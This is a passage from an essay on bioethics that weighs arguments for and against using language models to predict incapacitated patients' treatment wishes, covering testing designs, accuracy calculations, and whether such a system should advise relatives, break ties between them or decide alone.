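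In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin doubts that language models are the right tool for predicting patients' wishes. They learn to predict the next word, and being good at one kind of prediction doesn't make a system good at another. Sharadin compares them to climate models, which couldn't predict medical wishes no matter how much data they had. The comparison seems unfair, because people write about illness and dying, and atmospheric data contain nothing about either. Sharadin's stronger objection is that small changes in the wording or punctuation of a question can change a model's answer, so somebody would have to show that the chosen wording works for every kind of medical decision.

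Sharadin also worries that a system trained only for accuracy might change people's wishes to make them easier to predict. This could happen to someone who spends years discussing medical dilemmas with the system, but not to a patient who is already unconscious, so the worry applies more to the version in Singapore than to one that reads old emails. Sharadin would rather give people strong incentives to write advance directives, perhaps by requiring one for subsidised non-emergency care.

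The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that the system fails even if it works as intended. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma:

1. Either the patient's records contain evidence of her own values that bears on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, her family and doctors can examine that evidence directly, so the system is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the system fills the gap with patterns from other people, so it is unhelpful.
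4. So the system is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

Marchegiani adds that it is worse than unnecessary in the first case, because training removes the context of the patient's remarks. A remark about never wanting to live on a machine might have been a joke, or twenty years old. In the second case it can mislead, because the answer may sound like the patient but come from population averages. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Her family would then work out with the doctors what the statements mean.

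The second step is the weakest, because evidence can be relevant without being easy to interpret. Suppose Ana answered forty questions that asked her to weigh a longer life against pain, independence and her sister's time, but none of them described her present condition. A relative who read all forty answers might still not know what they imply, while a simple model could use them to work out how much weight Ana gives to each factor. The dilemma is stronger when the records are ordinary emails, most of which have nothing to do with medicine.

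The proponents had replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They accept that wording affects a model's answers, but point out that it affects people's answers too, and say that only experiments can settle whether the system works. Some critics would rather spend the money on improving advance directives. The proponents reply that decades of effort have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. This evidence is about planning as people now practise it, so it doesn't show that incentives as strong as the ones Sharadin favours would fail.

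They also imagine the system giving a reason for its prediction, such as a 1990 email in which a patient called John said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Marchegiani's search tool would find the same email. The two sides are closer here than their papers' titles suggest, and a system could show both a prediction and the patient's words. Someone should check that the email exists. Even if it does, it may have had little to do with the language model's prediction.

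Interview-based simulations of Americans matched about 68% of people's actual answers on a social survey. Their reported accuracy of about 85% is relative to how often people repeated their own answers when retested, which was about 80% of the time (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). It is therefore misleading for proponents to cite these simulations when they say that a P4 with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives. Relatives' accuracy is also about 68%, but this is a coincidence, since the survey and the medical studies asked very different questions.

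### Testing a prediction nobody can confirm

Earp and colleagues give four reasons nobody can confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She may have left no record of what she wanted, and she cannot tell anyone now. If doctors withhold treatment, she may die without ever being able to answer. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

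They recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, using the same imagined scenarios that produced the 68%. This compares relatives and machines fairly, but both could do well on the test and still be wrong about real patients. For example, a healthy person may say she would refuse a feeding tube because she imagines having one on an otherwise normal day.

Wishes also change. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay the same, but about 30% change theirs unpredictably. Suppose a system predicts 80% of healthy people's yes-or-no answers correctly, and 30% of those answers later reverse regardless of whether the system got them right. Its accuracy for the later wishes is

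0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

because it is right about the people it predicted correctly who didn't change, and about those it got wrong who did. An old advance directive has the same problem, though its author can at least revise it while she is able to.

A better test would follow people whose illness is likely to take away their capacity to decide. The system would make sealed predictions from what they said while healthy. Researchers would then ask them about the same treatments after the diagnosis, and again shortly before they lost capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people close to losing capacity and asking those who recover. Patients asked before they lose capacity are still answering questions about a future state, but they know much more about the illness than a healthy volunteer does.

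People also disagree about what the system should predict. Earp and colleagues say it should aim for the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would in fact choose something else. If she refused an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, they wouldn't withhold it when she is unconscious.

Discounting refusals caused by fear is humane, but it makes the system harder to test. If the system predicts that Ana would accept the drug and she says no, its developers can blame fear and count the prediction as correct. They could prevent this by stating before the test which refusals they will discount. While Ana can still speak, they could also ask her whether she wants doctors to set her fear aside.

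### Advising, breaking a tie or deciding alone

Shalowitz and colleagues distinguish using a prediction to inform a surrogate from using it instead of a surrogate. Using it to settle a disagreement between relatives falls between the two. The system's required accuracy depends on which of these roles it has.

Suppose Ana's sister is right about yes-or-no treatment decisions 68% of the time, and the system's mistakes are independent of hers:

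| System's accuracy | If they agree, probability that both are right | If they disagree, probability that the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% | 52% |
| 85% | 92% | 73% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

A system that is right 70% of the time, about as good as the Swiss one, can therefore be useful as an adviser. When it agrees with Ana's sister, she can be more confident, though less than the table shows if they tend to make the same mistakes. When it disagrees, there is almost no reason, based on the table, to follow it instead of her, but she should look for more evidence, such as an old conversation or a letter.

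A prediction meant only as advice can still end up deciding the matter. Critics quoted by Earp and colleagues worry that distressed relatives will find it hard to resist a system that seems to give a direct, numerical answer. Ana's sister should therefore write down her own view and her reasons before she sees the prediction. The system should also show her what it based the prediction on, so that she can reject a remark she knows was a joke.

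Using the system to break a tie between relatives takes stronger and more specific evidence. When S's husband and parents disagree, their opinions may roughly cancel out, but the system still needs to do more than beat a coin toss across all patients. Families are more likely to disagree when a patient's wishes are hard to read, and the system may also be less accurate for those patients. It might be right about 80% of patients overall but only 55% of those whose relatives disagree. Its developers would need to test it separately on families who disagree, including disagreements that arise when one relative has more to gain or lose than another.

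If the system decides alone, nobody who knows the patient can catch its mistakes, and some of them are fatal. Let p be the probability that she would refuse the treatment. Let D be how bad it is to stop treatment she wanted, and T how bad it is to continue treatment she didn't want. Stopping does less expected harm than continuing when

(1 − p) · D < p · T, or p > D / (D + T)

If wrongly stopping treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the system would need to be more than 90% sure that the patient would refuse. It can't get the nine-to-one ratio from its accuracy figures, because the ratio is a value judgment, and patients may disagree about it. Someone who dreads years of unwanted treatment might choose a much lower ratio.

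When the system says it is 90% sure about patients like her, it also has to be right nine times in ten. In the kidney study, GPT-4's average confidence was about 79 out of 100, and its accuracy was 80.0%. That is encouraging, but an average doesn't show how accurate it is when it says it is 90% sure. None of the results here comes close to justifying a system that stops life-saving treatment on its own.

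The claim is difficult to check when a patient has no relatives or friends to ask. Earp and colleagues argue that a system as good as a typical surrogate could be a major improvement for her, because her care might otherwise not reflect her preferences at all. Several studies lend support to this argument, since they found doctors even worse than relatives at predicting patients' wishes. But a mistake about her is also the least likely to be noticed. Her doctors could still consider the prediction, with an independent person reviewing the evidence and arguing against the prediction before they act.

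Patients can also decide in advance how much power the system gets, although their permission wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in a directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a prediction to guide their care. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a prototype to speak for them in care planning, then sorted the participants' requests by how independently the AI would act and how much control people would keep.

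The most promising use of a P4 may be before a patient loses the ability to speak. Two of the critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that it could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. Ana could first answer a set of medical scenarios on her own, then compare her answers with the system's sealed predictions and discuss the differences with her sister. If she signed the corrected directive, her doctors could follow it and would need the system only for situations the directive didn't cover.
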